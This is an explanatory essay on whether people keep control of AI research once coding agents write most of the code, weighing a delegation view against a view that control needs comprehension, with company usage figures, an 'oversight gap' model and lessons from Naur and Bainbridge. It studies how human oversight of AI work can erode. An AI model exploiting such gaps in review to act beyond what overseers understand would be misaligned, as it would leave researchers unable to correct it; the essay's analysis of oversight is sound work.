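# Whether people still control AI research when AI writes most of the code

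## What people and AI each do in AI research today

AI research and development is the work of making AI systems more capable and more reliable. Researchers think of a change, test it in experiments and, if it helps, build it into the next model. Until about 2023, people at the leading companies typed the code themselves. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they handed over whole files, and later hours of work at a time, to systems that could both write and run code. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at these companies. People still set the goals and approve the results, but there is disagreement over how much control that leaves them.

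In a hypothetical case, a researcher suspects that a model does badly on long calculations because of how its training data presents them. At the end of the day she writes a paragraph stating what she wants to find out, what score would count as success and how much computing time may be used. She gives it to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. Overnight the agent writes the data-processing scripts, starts four small training runs, restarts one that crashed, and passes parts of the job to other agents. In the morning she reads a one-page summary with a chart and a recommendation, asks for one rerun, and approves the change without looking at any of the perhaps three thousand lines of code behind the chart.

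She provided the direction, which means choosing research goals, priorities and what counts as done. The agents did the implementation, which means writing the code, running the experiments and producing the results that serve a chosen goal. If she had stopped the agent at midnight to tell it that it was using the wrong dataset, that would have been an intervention, which is when a person corrects, redirects or takes over from an agent during a task. To make a change permanent, the agent submits it to the team's shared codebase as a pull request. In code review, someone other than the author reads the proposed change before the team accepts, or merges, it.

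A person comprehends a piece of work if she can explain, without AI help, what it does, why it is designed that way and how it can fail. The researcher in the example might be able to do that, since she may have run a hundred similar experiments by hand, but nothing in the night's routine required her to.

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its Claude models in its own research, describes a project from April 2026 in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents could score each attempt by how much it closed the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running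 time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

### Who does each stage

People still choose what to work on. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September report on its own use of agents, says that people at the company still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI also sorted the text that its researchers' agents produced by the kind of work it served, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. That is decent evidence that people do most of the planning, but it is weaker than it looks because OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A decision to drop one project for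 another may take twenty tokens and the code that follows may take two million, so planning would be a small fraction of the total even if agents did a lot of it.

Who designs the experiments is less settled. The agents in Anthropic's supervision project designed all of the experiments, on a problem that came with a way to score results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave recent models the harder task of inventing a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. (In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.) The best attempt reached 15% of the published technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. So agents can design a long series of experiments, but whether those experiments produce a useful result seems to depend a great deal on the problem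 people give them.

Agents write most of the code, and one Anthropic employee reported going about five months without writing any. But agents' ability is uneven, even within engineering. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on figures that OpenAI released in November. Agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

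Running experiments and diagnosing failed runs have also shifted to agents. At Anthropic, training jobs began failing by the tens of thousands after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that such a job usually takes two to three days. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over more of this work, and one team has stopped holding the sessions.

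Agents can run the whole loop of trying a change, timing it and trying again when the goal and the measure are both fixed. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-times figure as a real-world gain in training speed, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

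People and AI share the work of analysis, and the division between them is changing. Agents read the logs and draft the summary, and a person decides whether to believe it. Anthropic says people are still better at knowing which results to trust, "for now". Yet one of its employees included evaluation in the models' work, describing the current division as "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate" them.

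People still make most of the decisions about what to do next, and Anthropic has tried to measure how long their advantage might last. Its staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a detour that later proved unhelpful. They showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, was judged to have the better idea 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that the models are improving at this task, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than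 Anthropic's researchers, because the 129 moments were selected for the researchers' poor choices.

### What the companies count

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code as a preview, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure counts lines that went into production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably an underestimate, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

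The difference between those two counts matters more for research than for ordinary software. A script written to test one idea and then thrown away may never become a pull request. Code review normally happens when code is merged, so researchers can base a decision on a chart from such a script without a second reader having looked at the code.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

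At Google, AI generates 75% of new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Google announced the figure in April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025. It covers new code across the company, most of which has nothing to do with AI research, and Google has not explained whether it counts lines, suggestions or accepted changes. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with Anthropic's 80%.

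OpenAI measures time instead. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents' total running time was still below the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours of human work, and notes that the count includes agents running side by side and agents started by other agents. Time spent on failed work also counts, so four agents that spend an afternoon on the same dead end add two agent-workdays. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model time a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.

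The same report found that, over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that by November agents were finishing 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours. The two figures can't be read as a trend because the tasks differ in length, and the September figure on interventions is a share of successful tasks, while the November figure is a share of all the tasks researchers delegated.

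In an interview on November 29, 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug the next systems, so on this account too, people are still involved in the work.

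### Why lines of code overstate progress

Anthropic has released three estimates of how much AI has sped up its own work, and the estimates are smaller the more directly they measure research. Code per engineer rose eightfold. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects that this figure, too, was somewhat high. In August the company said in its Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

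Part of the explanation is that AI makes code easier to produce, so people use it for work they would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, so nobody would have done it without AI. The fixes were worth making and added many lines to the count, but they don't make a new model arrive four years sooner.

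Speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step took, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose writing code used to take half of a researcher's week and agents make it 8 times as fast. Coding now takes a sixteenth of the old week and everything else still takes half, so the same work takes nine sixteenths of the time, an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 2 times. The researcher then spends most of the week on things agents don't speed up, such as waiting for computing time, choosing between ideas, and reading what the agents produced. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

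### A scale of automation

A better measure would look at research task by task. Tests of what models can do no longer help much here. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's report of the same name, notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to measure further improvement.

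Economists study automation using O\*NET, a database that breaks about a thousand American jobs down into their tasks, but its entries are too coarse for studying AI research. One task it lists for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost any work in the field. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a finer list for AI research in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. It has more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI used the same headings to sort its agents' output. Epoch AI's researchers then rated how far current AI automates each task.

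| Rating | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | The whole task |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The task, in the same way as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
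| 4, leads | Most of the task from start to finish, after a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and invites corrections. Still, as the levels are worded, the human role changes in kind as well as in size. At level 2, the person reviews everything. At level 3, she no longer has to, but she joins the pieces together, which is hard to do without some idea of how each one works. At level 4, she only supervises, corrects course and approves, and she can do all of that from a summary and a chart.

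"Leads" is therefore a weaker assurance of human control than it may sound. When a company says AI leads some share of its research, it means that people supervise and approve that share. That description fits both a researcher who could rebuild the whole experiment from memory and the one in the opening example, who opened none of the code. The scale was proposed for tracking automation, so it treats the two as the same case, though they may differ greatly in how much they control the research.

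Anthropic's figure for the share of lines Claude wrote and OpenAI's figure for the hours its agents ran also don't measure whether anyone understands the result. Interventions are better evidence, since a person who redirects an agent was at least paying attention. But a researcher can send an agent back because a number looks wrong without knowing why it is wrong. A fall in interventions is even harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has dropped steadily for a year, even on the most open-ended tasks, and offers this as evidence that the code works. Working code probably explains most of the drop. But the rate would also drop if staff were losing the ability to notice when they should step in, and no one can distinguish the two causes from the rate alone.

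The testimony on this is only anecdotal. One Anthropic employee described days when everything works and their own contribution seems not to matter, and other days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

### Three views of control

Views differ on whether people still control AI research if they choose its goals and approve its results but no longer read or understand the work in between. One view is that they do, because whoever picks the problem and judges the outcome steers the research, as the head of a large laboratory steers experiments that other people carry out. Another is that control requires oversight, which means understanding the research process and using that understanding to direct it, so approval without comprehension is mostly a formality. A third is that people need not read the work themselves as long as automated checks, such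 as tests, AI reviewers and monitoring systems, reliably catch what a careful reader would.

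## The case that choosing goals and judging results is enough

On the delegation view, people control AI research as long as they choose its goals and judge its results. This fits how research worked before coding agents. An AI researcher in 2020 relied on software libraries, compilers and chips she had never inspected, and nobody thought she had lost control of her experiments. If control required inspecting everything an experiment depends on, researchers would not have had it for decades.

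The argument has five steps:

1. A person controls a research project if its course depends on what she decides, so that a different decision would have sent it somewhere else.
2. The course of an AI research project depends mainly on which goals people set, how much computing power each goal gets, whether they accept or reject the results, and whether they stop the work.
3. At the leading companies, people make these decisions.
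4. Nobody has to read code to make any of them.
5. So people can control research whose code they have never read.

A researcher can stop a project without reading its code. If she distrusts a training run, she can cut off its computing power without knowing what is wrong with it. Accepting a result is harder because she needs a reason to believe it. But that reason might be that a separate team repeated the experiment and got the same result, which she can learn without reading the code.

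But the definition of control in the first step is too broad. A blindfolded driver can change where the car goes by turning the wheel, but she isn't in control because she can't tell where each turn leads. The delegation view works only if people can learn enough from goals and results to tell where their choices lead.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) came close to testing whether choosing goals and judging results is enough. They hired 24 experts and gave each an AI research problem. Each expert described experiments in words, a coding agent wrote and ran the code, and the expert received a report without ever seeing the code. The experts could still do real research this way, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems where an expert could greatly improve on a weak starting solution. But a scoring program marked every attempt, which gave the experts a reliable score that most research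 lacks.

One team at OpenAI has built a software product using this division of work, which *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) sums up as "Humans steer. Agents execute." In five months, three engineers (later seven) merged about 1,500 pull requests and ended up with around a million lines of code, none of it typed by hand. People set priorities, turn users' feedback into conditions that the finished work must meet, and check the outcome. They may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents do almost all of the reviewing. Lopopolo treats human attention as the one scarce resource. This adds another argument for delegation, because an engineer who spends the day reading code has less time to ask whether the work was worth doing.

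The product had hundreds of users inside OpenAI who would notice if it broke, so the team had a good way to judge results. The engineers were also closer to the code than you would think from the slogan. They used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", and later turned what they had learned into rules that agents now enforce. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how well the design of such a codebase will stay coherent over years.

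### The laboratory head and the executive

Everyone would agree that a professor of cell biology is in charge of her laboratory, even if she hasn't done an experiment herself for fifteen years. She picks the questions, decides which projects get money and staff, reads the drafts, and can close a project down. Staff at AI companies sometimes talk about agents as if they were junior members of such a team. After Claude finished a piece of work in a day or two with little help, one Anthropic employee wrote that they would have been "mildly impressed" by the same results from a junior colleague.

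The comparison holds for most of what the professor does from her office, but it fails when a result looks wrong. She can ask the student who ran the experiment why he threw out two samples, and then ask a second student whether the explanation makes sense. She has delegated the understanding along with the work, but people in her lab still have it. When agents have designed and run an experiment, there may be no person she can ask. She could ask the agent, and it might well answer correctly. But if she can't follow the work, she can't tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one, except by asking another agent.

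The professor also spent years at the bench, so she knows how experiments go wrong. Most senior AI researchers today have equivalent experience, because they wrote their own code until a year or two ago. Someone who starts in 2027 and only ever directs agents won't have it.

Executives are a better comparison for people who never had the technical skill. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, a newsletter article by a business school professor, describes a class at the University of Pennsylvania in which students had four days to create a startup with AI tools. Most were in the executive MBA programme, and few had ever coded. The professor estimated that they got about ten times as far as earlier classes had in a full semester, and he credits their skill at delegation. Good instructions to an agent state the purpose of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, what counts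 as done and what to check before reporting back. Managers write such instructions all the time. Lopopolo makes a similar comparison to running a large engineering organisation, where leaders enforce firm boundaries and leave teams free within them.

But the students were doctors and managers who had learned on the job to spot problems in medical reports and financial models. The professor himself says that subject expertise improves both the instructions and the evaluation. An executive who lacks that expertise has other protection, such as auditors, a finance department and customers who complain when the product fails. Someone can also try out a startup's prototype in a few minutes. But no customer will complain if a finding that one training method beats another is wrong, and the first sign of the error may be a disappointing model several months later.

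### The programmer and the compiler

Programmers rarely read assembly, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out. They write in a more readable language and trust a compiler to translate it. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see the use of AI in research as no less mundane than the move from machine code to modern programming languages. *I still care about the code* (2025), an essay by a technologist at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, quotes people who expect that nobody will look at AI-written code, as happened with assembly, but it disagrees with them. If those people are right, the prompt is the new source code, and reading an agent's output is as unnecessary as reading a compiler's.

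Compilers differ from language models because a programming language has a specification and a prompt doesn't. Java's 892-page specification defines what each piece of code will do, and if a program behaves differently, the tools have a bug that someone can fix. The usual reply to the compiler comparison is that a compiler gives the same output every time and a language model doesn't, but *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, a programmer's blog post, explains why this difference is not the important one. If a compiler chose at random which of the processor's storage slots to use for each value, its output would differ every time and the programs would still work. Anyone can also set a language model to repeat itself exactly, and its code will be no more reliable.

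Even a precise request can leave something open. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an article from a software security company, describes asking three leading models of the time to translate a C function that adds one to a whole number into Python. All three gave the obvious translation and missed that it changed the function's meaning. In C, whole numbers have a maximum size, and the language doesn't define what happens when a program exceeds it. In Python, they can keep growing. The correct translation depends on what the original programmer expected to happen at the limit, and the C code doesn't contain that information.

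The blog post *But LLMs are not deterministic!* defends the comparison by replying that it was only ever about a step up in abstraction, and that all engineering combines unreliable components. This is a fair point, but engineers who build with unreliable parts measure how often the parts fail and design around the failures. So the reply supports adding checks to agents' work, which differs from the delegation view.

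How an agent fills the gaps in an instruction can change a research finding. Suppose a researcher tells an agent to remove duplicates from the training data and measure the effect. One agent removes only exact copies. Another also removes passages that share most of their words, and so discards ten times as much text. Both followed the instruction, but they may reach opposite conclusions about whether removing duplicates helps. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* describes the same problem in neuroscience, where even "correlation" has several definitions and the choice of definition can change the answer. Scientists often begin with a vague question that becomes precise only after they have worked with the data, so if agents do all of that work, they also decide part of what the question is.

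A case from Trail of Bits shows how much people can catch by judging results. A developer ran Vendetect, the company's tool for detecting copied code, and it crashed. Claude blamed a function that calls itself repeatedly, rewrote it, and submitted a detailed pull request. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool's output was now empty and its tests failed. The crash was actually caused by two files whose names differed only in a capital letter, which the developer's Mac treated as the same name.

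The reviewer caught the mistake by looking at the output and running the tests, which is how review should work under the delegation view. If he had defined success as stopping the crash, he would have accepted a broken tool. He also doubted the explanation, partly because he knew from the code that this function could call itself only a few times.

### Who decides what in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has the largest set of data on how people and agents divide decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions in response to each prompt. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

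A model produced those figures by reading the transcripts, listing the meaningful decisions in each session, and crediting each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, which settle the goal, the approach and the standard for finished work, from execution decisions, which settle details such as which files to edit and which commands to run. Anthropic could check some of the model's other labels against automatic logs, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions it labelled as creating or modifying code. But no log records whose idea something was. When Claude offers three plans and the user replies "the second one", the user has made a decision, but Claude wrote the options. Counting decisions also gives the choice of a research question the same weight as any other decision.

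The study also supports the idea that people can direct technical work without technical training. The model counted a session as a verified success if it judged the session successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached a verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Knowledge of the problem mattered more. The model rated each user's expertise at the specific task, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules her script had to enforce. Novices' sessions reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

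The link between expertise and success is probably somewhat weaker than it looks, because the model rated both from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. A person whose session went badly for other reasons might therefore look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, task value, month and subject, but this doesn't remove the problem.

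These users also differ greatly from researchers at a leading AI company. The accountant can be an expert in accounting without knowing any Python. But much of an AI researcher's expertise is about what training code does and how it fails, so her knowledge of the problem is hard to separate from her knowledge of the code. Ordinary users also tend to know what a correct answer looks like, while a researcher often runs an experiment because she doesn't. And the study excluded sessions that ran without a person taking part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use. Those sessions may well include agents that work overnight on a researcher's instructions.

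### Whether AI is taking over direction

The delegation view assumes that people keep the decisions that matter, and the main objection is that they are handing those to AI too. In the sessions that Anthropic studied, Claude already made about 30% of the planning decisions. Agents designed every experiment in the project on weak supervisors and strong models, and Anthropic described direction-setting as "the only meaningful role" that people had played.

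Anthropic ran its next-step experiment to see whether researchers' role is shrinking. Models proposed a way forward at 129 moments where a researcher had taken a detour. The moments came from sessions between January and March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. A Claude judge preferred the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

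Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement, which made it easier for the models to do better. A decent club player could likewise find a better move in many positions where a chess grandmaster had blundered. The judge preferred the models' ideas 64% of the time on these detours, but only about 20% of the time at moments when the human choice was strong. If all research consisted of these two kinds of moments and the rates held throughout, researchers would have to be on a detour at more than two thirds of their decisions for the model to have the better idea more than half the time.

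Hindsight may also have biased the judge. It had access to how each session ended, including the failure of the researcher's detour, but had no evidence of whether the model's suggestion would have worked, because nobody tried it. The check on strong moments rules out the simplest kind of bias, a Claude judge that always prefers Claude, but not hindsight. A judge that mostly scored whether the researcher's idea worked would favour the model on the failures and the researcher on the successes, which is the pattern Anthropic found. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because every model was tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, though, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points.

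*TasteVal* is stronger evidence because it scores real outcomes. Jaffe and Sherburn had models do the same task as their human experts, which was to describe experiments for the same coding agent to carry out. They compared how much computing time each needed to reach a given score. If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

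The multiplier of the best models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, so models are mainly reaching good results sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed the problems to give quick feedback and be easy to verify. Still, when someone has chosen the problem and a program can score the answer, it is hard to argue that choosing the next experiment requires a person.

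### Choosing the problem

Defenders of the delegation view can reply that someone had to choose the problem, and *TasteVal* doesn't test that choice. Toner and colleagues rank direction-setting and prioritisation as apparently the hardest research tasks to automate. People at AI companies often call this skill "research taste", meaning judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

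The evidence that people have better taste comes from several small or indirect tests. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Graders who didn't know which were which compared the proposals with summaries of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field. Almost all of the 2026 models did better than Snyder at designing a study that could answer its own question, though most still did worse at picking a question worth answering. But the human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were worth more, so it is unclear what the models were failing at.

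Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found nearly the reverse. They gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that work but were much worse at matching its concrete approaches. The test rewards similarity to published work, though, so an excellent idea that nobody published in 2026 would count as a miss.

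*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Humans did lead on this test, but partly because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where the raters felt confident and the scores were far apart. Before the raters discussed their disagreements, estimated agreement was 53%. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the raters had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which isn't long to form a considered opinion.

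Models also seem to approve unsound research proposals too readily. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested models on proposals derived from submissions to a machine-learning conference. With standard instructions, the models approved about 65% of the unsound ones. The figure was nearly the same whether the soundness labels came from the conference or from experts who saw only the proposals. A company that let such a model choose its projects would waste a lot of computing time.

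People probably still choose problems better than AI does, but it would be unwise to base the delegation view on that lead. Anthropic suggests that models may eventually acquire taste, as they acquired the ability to explain why a joke is funny. It also argues that taste matters less than researchers like to think, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

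A better defence is that people can keep the right to choose without being the best at choosing. Someone who commissions a house can overrule an architect with far better taste, because she will live in it. According to The Transmitter, people will direct science until AI knows better than they do which questions they want answered. Mohseni (2026) goes further in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, arguing that accountable people should decide which questions matter and what findings mean, even if AI outperforms them, because science exists to serve human ends. But he doesn't think direction is enough, and also requires that scientists remain able to explain, defend and contest the claims that AI helps to produce.

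The right to choose may also weaken in practice. If an AI's proposals usually turn out better, a research head who overrules them will fall behind a competitor who doesn't, and approving them becomes a habit. To watch for this, Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much computing power companies give to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. The ratio would show how far the people in charge trust AI's judgment about which experiments to run.

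Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which people keep setting directions and judging results while the work speeds up enormously. In that scenario, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000, or even 100,000. Each person would then direct as much work as 100 or 1,000 people do now. In an eight-hour day, that leaves just under five minutes for each person-day of work, or about 30 seconds in the larger case. Anthropic reports that its staff already have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. People at such a company could still make every decision in the delegation argument, but agents would have to prepare most of the options and the evidence for choosing between them.

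## The case that control requires understanding the work

A person with five minutes to judge an agent's full day of work can approve or reject it, but she doesn't have time to read it. On the comprehension view, she doesn't control that work, even if she has authority over it, because people control research only if they understand enough of it to notice when it is going wrong and to know what to do about it.

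*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a combination of understanding the research process and having informed control over it. Under this definition, a new manager who approves changes to a training system without knowing what they do lacks oversight, as does a retired engineer who thoroughly understands the system but has no say in it.

A definition of oversight makes it possible to ask how much oversight a piece of research needs and how much it gets. It can't settle the dispute, because someone who defends delegation could accept the definition and still argue that people can control research without oversight of that kind.

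### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues call the amount of oversight that research needs "oversight demand". Oversight capacity is the ability to provide that oversight, which depends on expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between oversight demand and the oversight that people achieve. A company can have a gap even when it has enough capacity, for example if it has plenty of qualified reviewers but decides that review is too slow.

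Automation can make the work easier to oversee. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it. Agents leave detailed logs, which AI tools can help people search. A company can also watch an agent continuously, which human employees would not accept. If agents come to make fewer mistakes than people, there will also be fewer to catch.

But automation can also widen the gap between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight people can provide. Agents produce far more code and run far more experiments, and their results may be harder to understand, for instance if they use unfamiliar mathematics. People who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and companies may employ fewer of them. If progress speeds up, each decision to build a new model may also lead to a bigger jump in ability and so deserve more scrutiny.

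Suppose ten researchers make 40 changes a week to their training code, and a knowledgeable colleague needs an hour to check each one. Then agents take over the coding and make eight times as many changes. The agents write cleaner code, so each change takes half an hour to check, and each researcher can now spare 12 hours a week for review instead of 5.

| Per week | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
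| Changes | 40 | 320 |
| Hours of review needed (demand) | 40 | 160 |
| Hours of review available (capacity) | 50 | 120 |
| Hours of review done | 40 | 60 |
| Oversight gap, in hours | 0 | 100 |

The team can review more than twice as much as before, but the demand for review has quadrupled. Even if the researchers spent every available hour on review, they would fall 40 hours short. In practice they spend half of those hours on new experiments, so the gap is 100 hours. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers could spend the time automation saves on new experiments, which would also increase the demand for review.

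Hours are a crude unit, since an hour from the person who designed the training system is worth more than an hour from a newcomer. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track what share of AI-generated code and analysis is later found to have defects, and compare work that people oversaw closely with work they hardly looked at. If the defect rates were similar, light review would probably be enough for that kind of work. However, the measure includes only defects that someone eventually finds, so a team that had lost the ability to find them could report a low defect rate.

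### What the makers of a program know

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University, argued that the text of a program leaves out much of what people need to know about it. He considered the main product of programming to be a "theory", meaning the programmers' understanding of how the program handles the problem it is meant to solve.

One of his examples is a compiler. The group that wrote it helped a second group extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. Even so, on several major points they proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, instead of using features that the documentation discussed at length. The original programmers spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple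 solutions. Later, other programmers took over the extended compiler without their help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

Naur took his sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone has a theory of an activity if she can do it well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can explain what each part of the code corresponds to in the real world and why it is written as it is. She can also see how best to change the program when people need something new from it. That depends on noticing that the new need resembles something the program already does. Naur thought nobody could write down rules for recognising every such resemblance, so documentation would always leave something out.

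On this account, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and people notice its death only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Code that agents wrote and no person has studied would be dead in this sense from its first day.

Naur called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory from documentation alone. His two cases, drawn from his own and his acquaintances' experience, can't establish that, and he then described such attempts as merely costly and likely to produce a theory that doesn't quite fit the code. Language models also weaken his argument from rules, because they recognise many resemblances that nobody has written down as rules. An agent might therefore be able to explain and modify a program as well as its makers could. People would then depend on the agent as the second group depended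 on the first. That arrangement worked for the compiler, but the second group were also compiler writers and could presumably recognise a better solution.

The argument also applies more to some research code than to the rest. Companies reuse and modify their training systems for one model after another, so they need people who know how the parts fit together. If researchers use a script to test one idea and then discard it, they mainly need to know whether it tested what they think it tested.

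### Taking over from an automated system

Even someone who once understood the work may not be able to step in years later. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined this problem in factories and power plants. Designers automate what they can and leave a person to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But manual skills deteriorate without use, and people learn how a plant behaves only by working with it and seeing what happens. Automation therefore leaves the operator less skilled, even though handling a failure takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The first researchers to direct coding agents are in much the same position as those former manual operators.

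An operator also needs to know what is happening now. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A researcher who intervenes after an agent has worked for eight hours may know a lot about training models but not that the agent changed a setting at 3 a.m. and based all its later work on that change.

Watching the system more closely doesn't help much, because experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she also can't check each decision as it happens. She can only judge whether the decisions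 seem acceptable, at what Bainbridge called a "meta-level". Bainbridge considered this an impossible task, since the plant installed the computer because her judgement wasn't good enough.

Under the delegation view, research leaders have a similar task, but they have some advantages over plant operators. An operator may have only minutes to respond, while a researcher can often stop an experiment and spend a week finding out what happened. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Judging a result can also be much easier than producing it. Someone can time a program and confirm that it runs faster even if she couldn't have written it. The task becomes impossible when people can neither follow the decisions nor independently judge the outcome.

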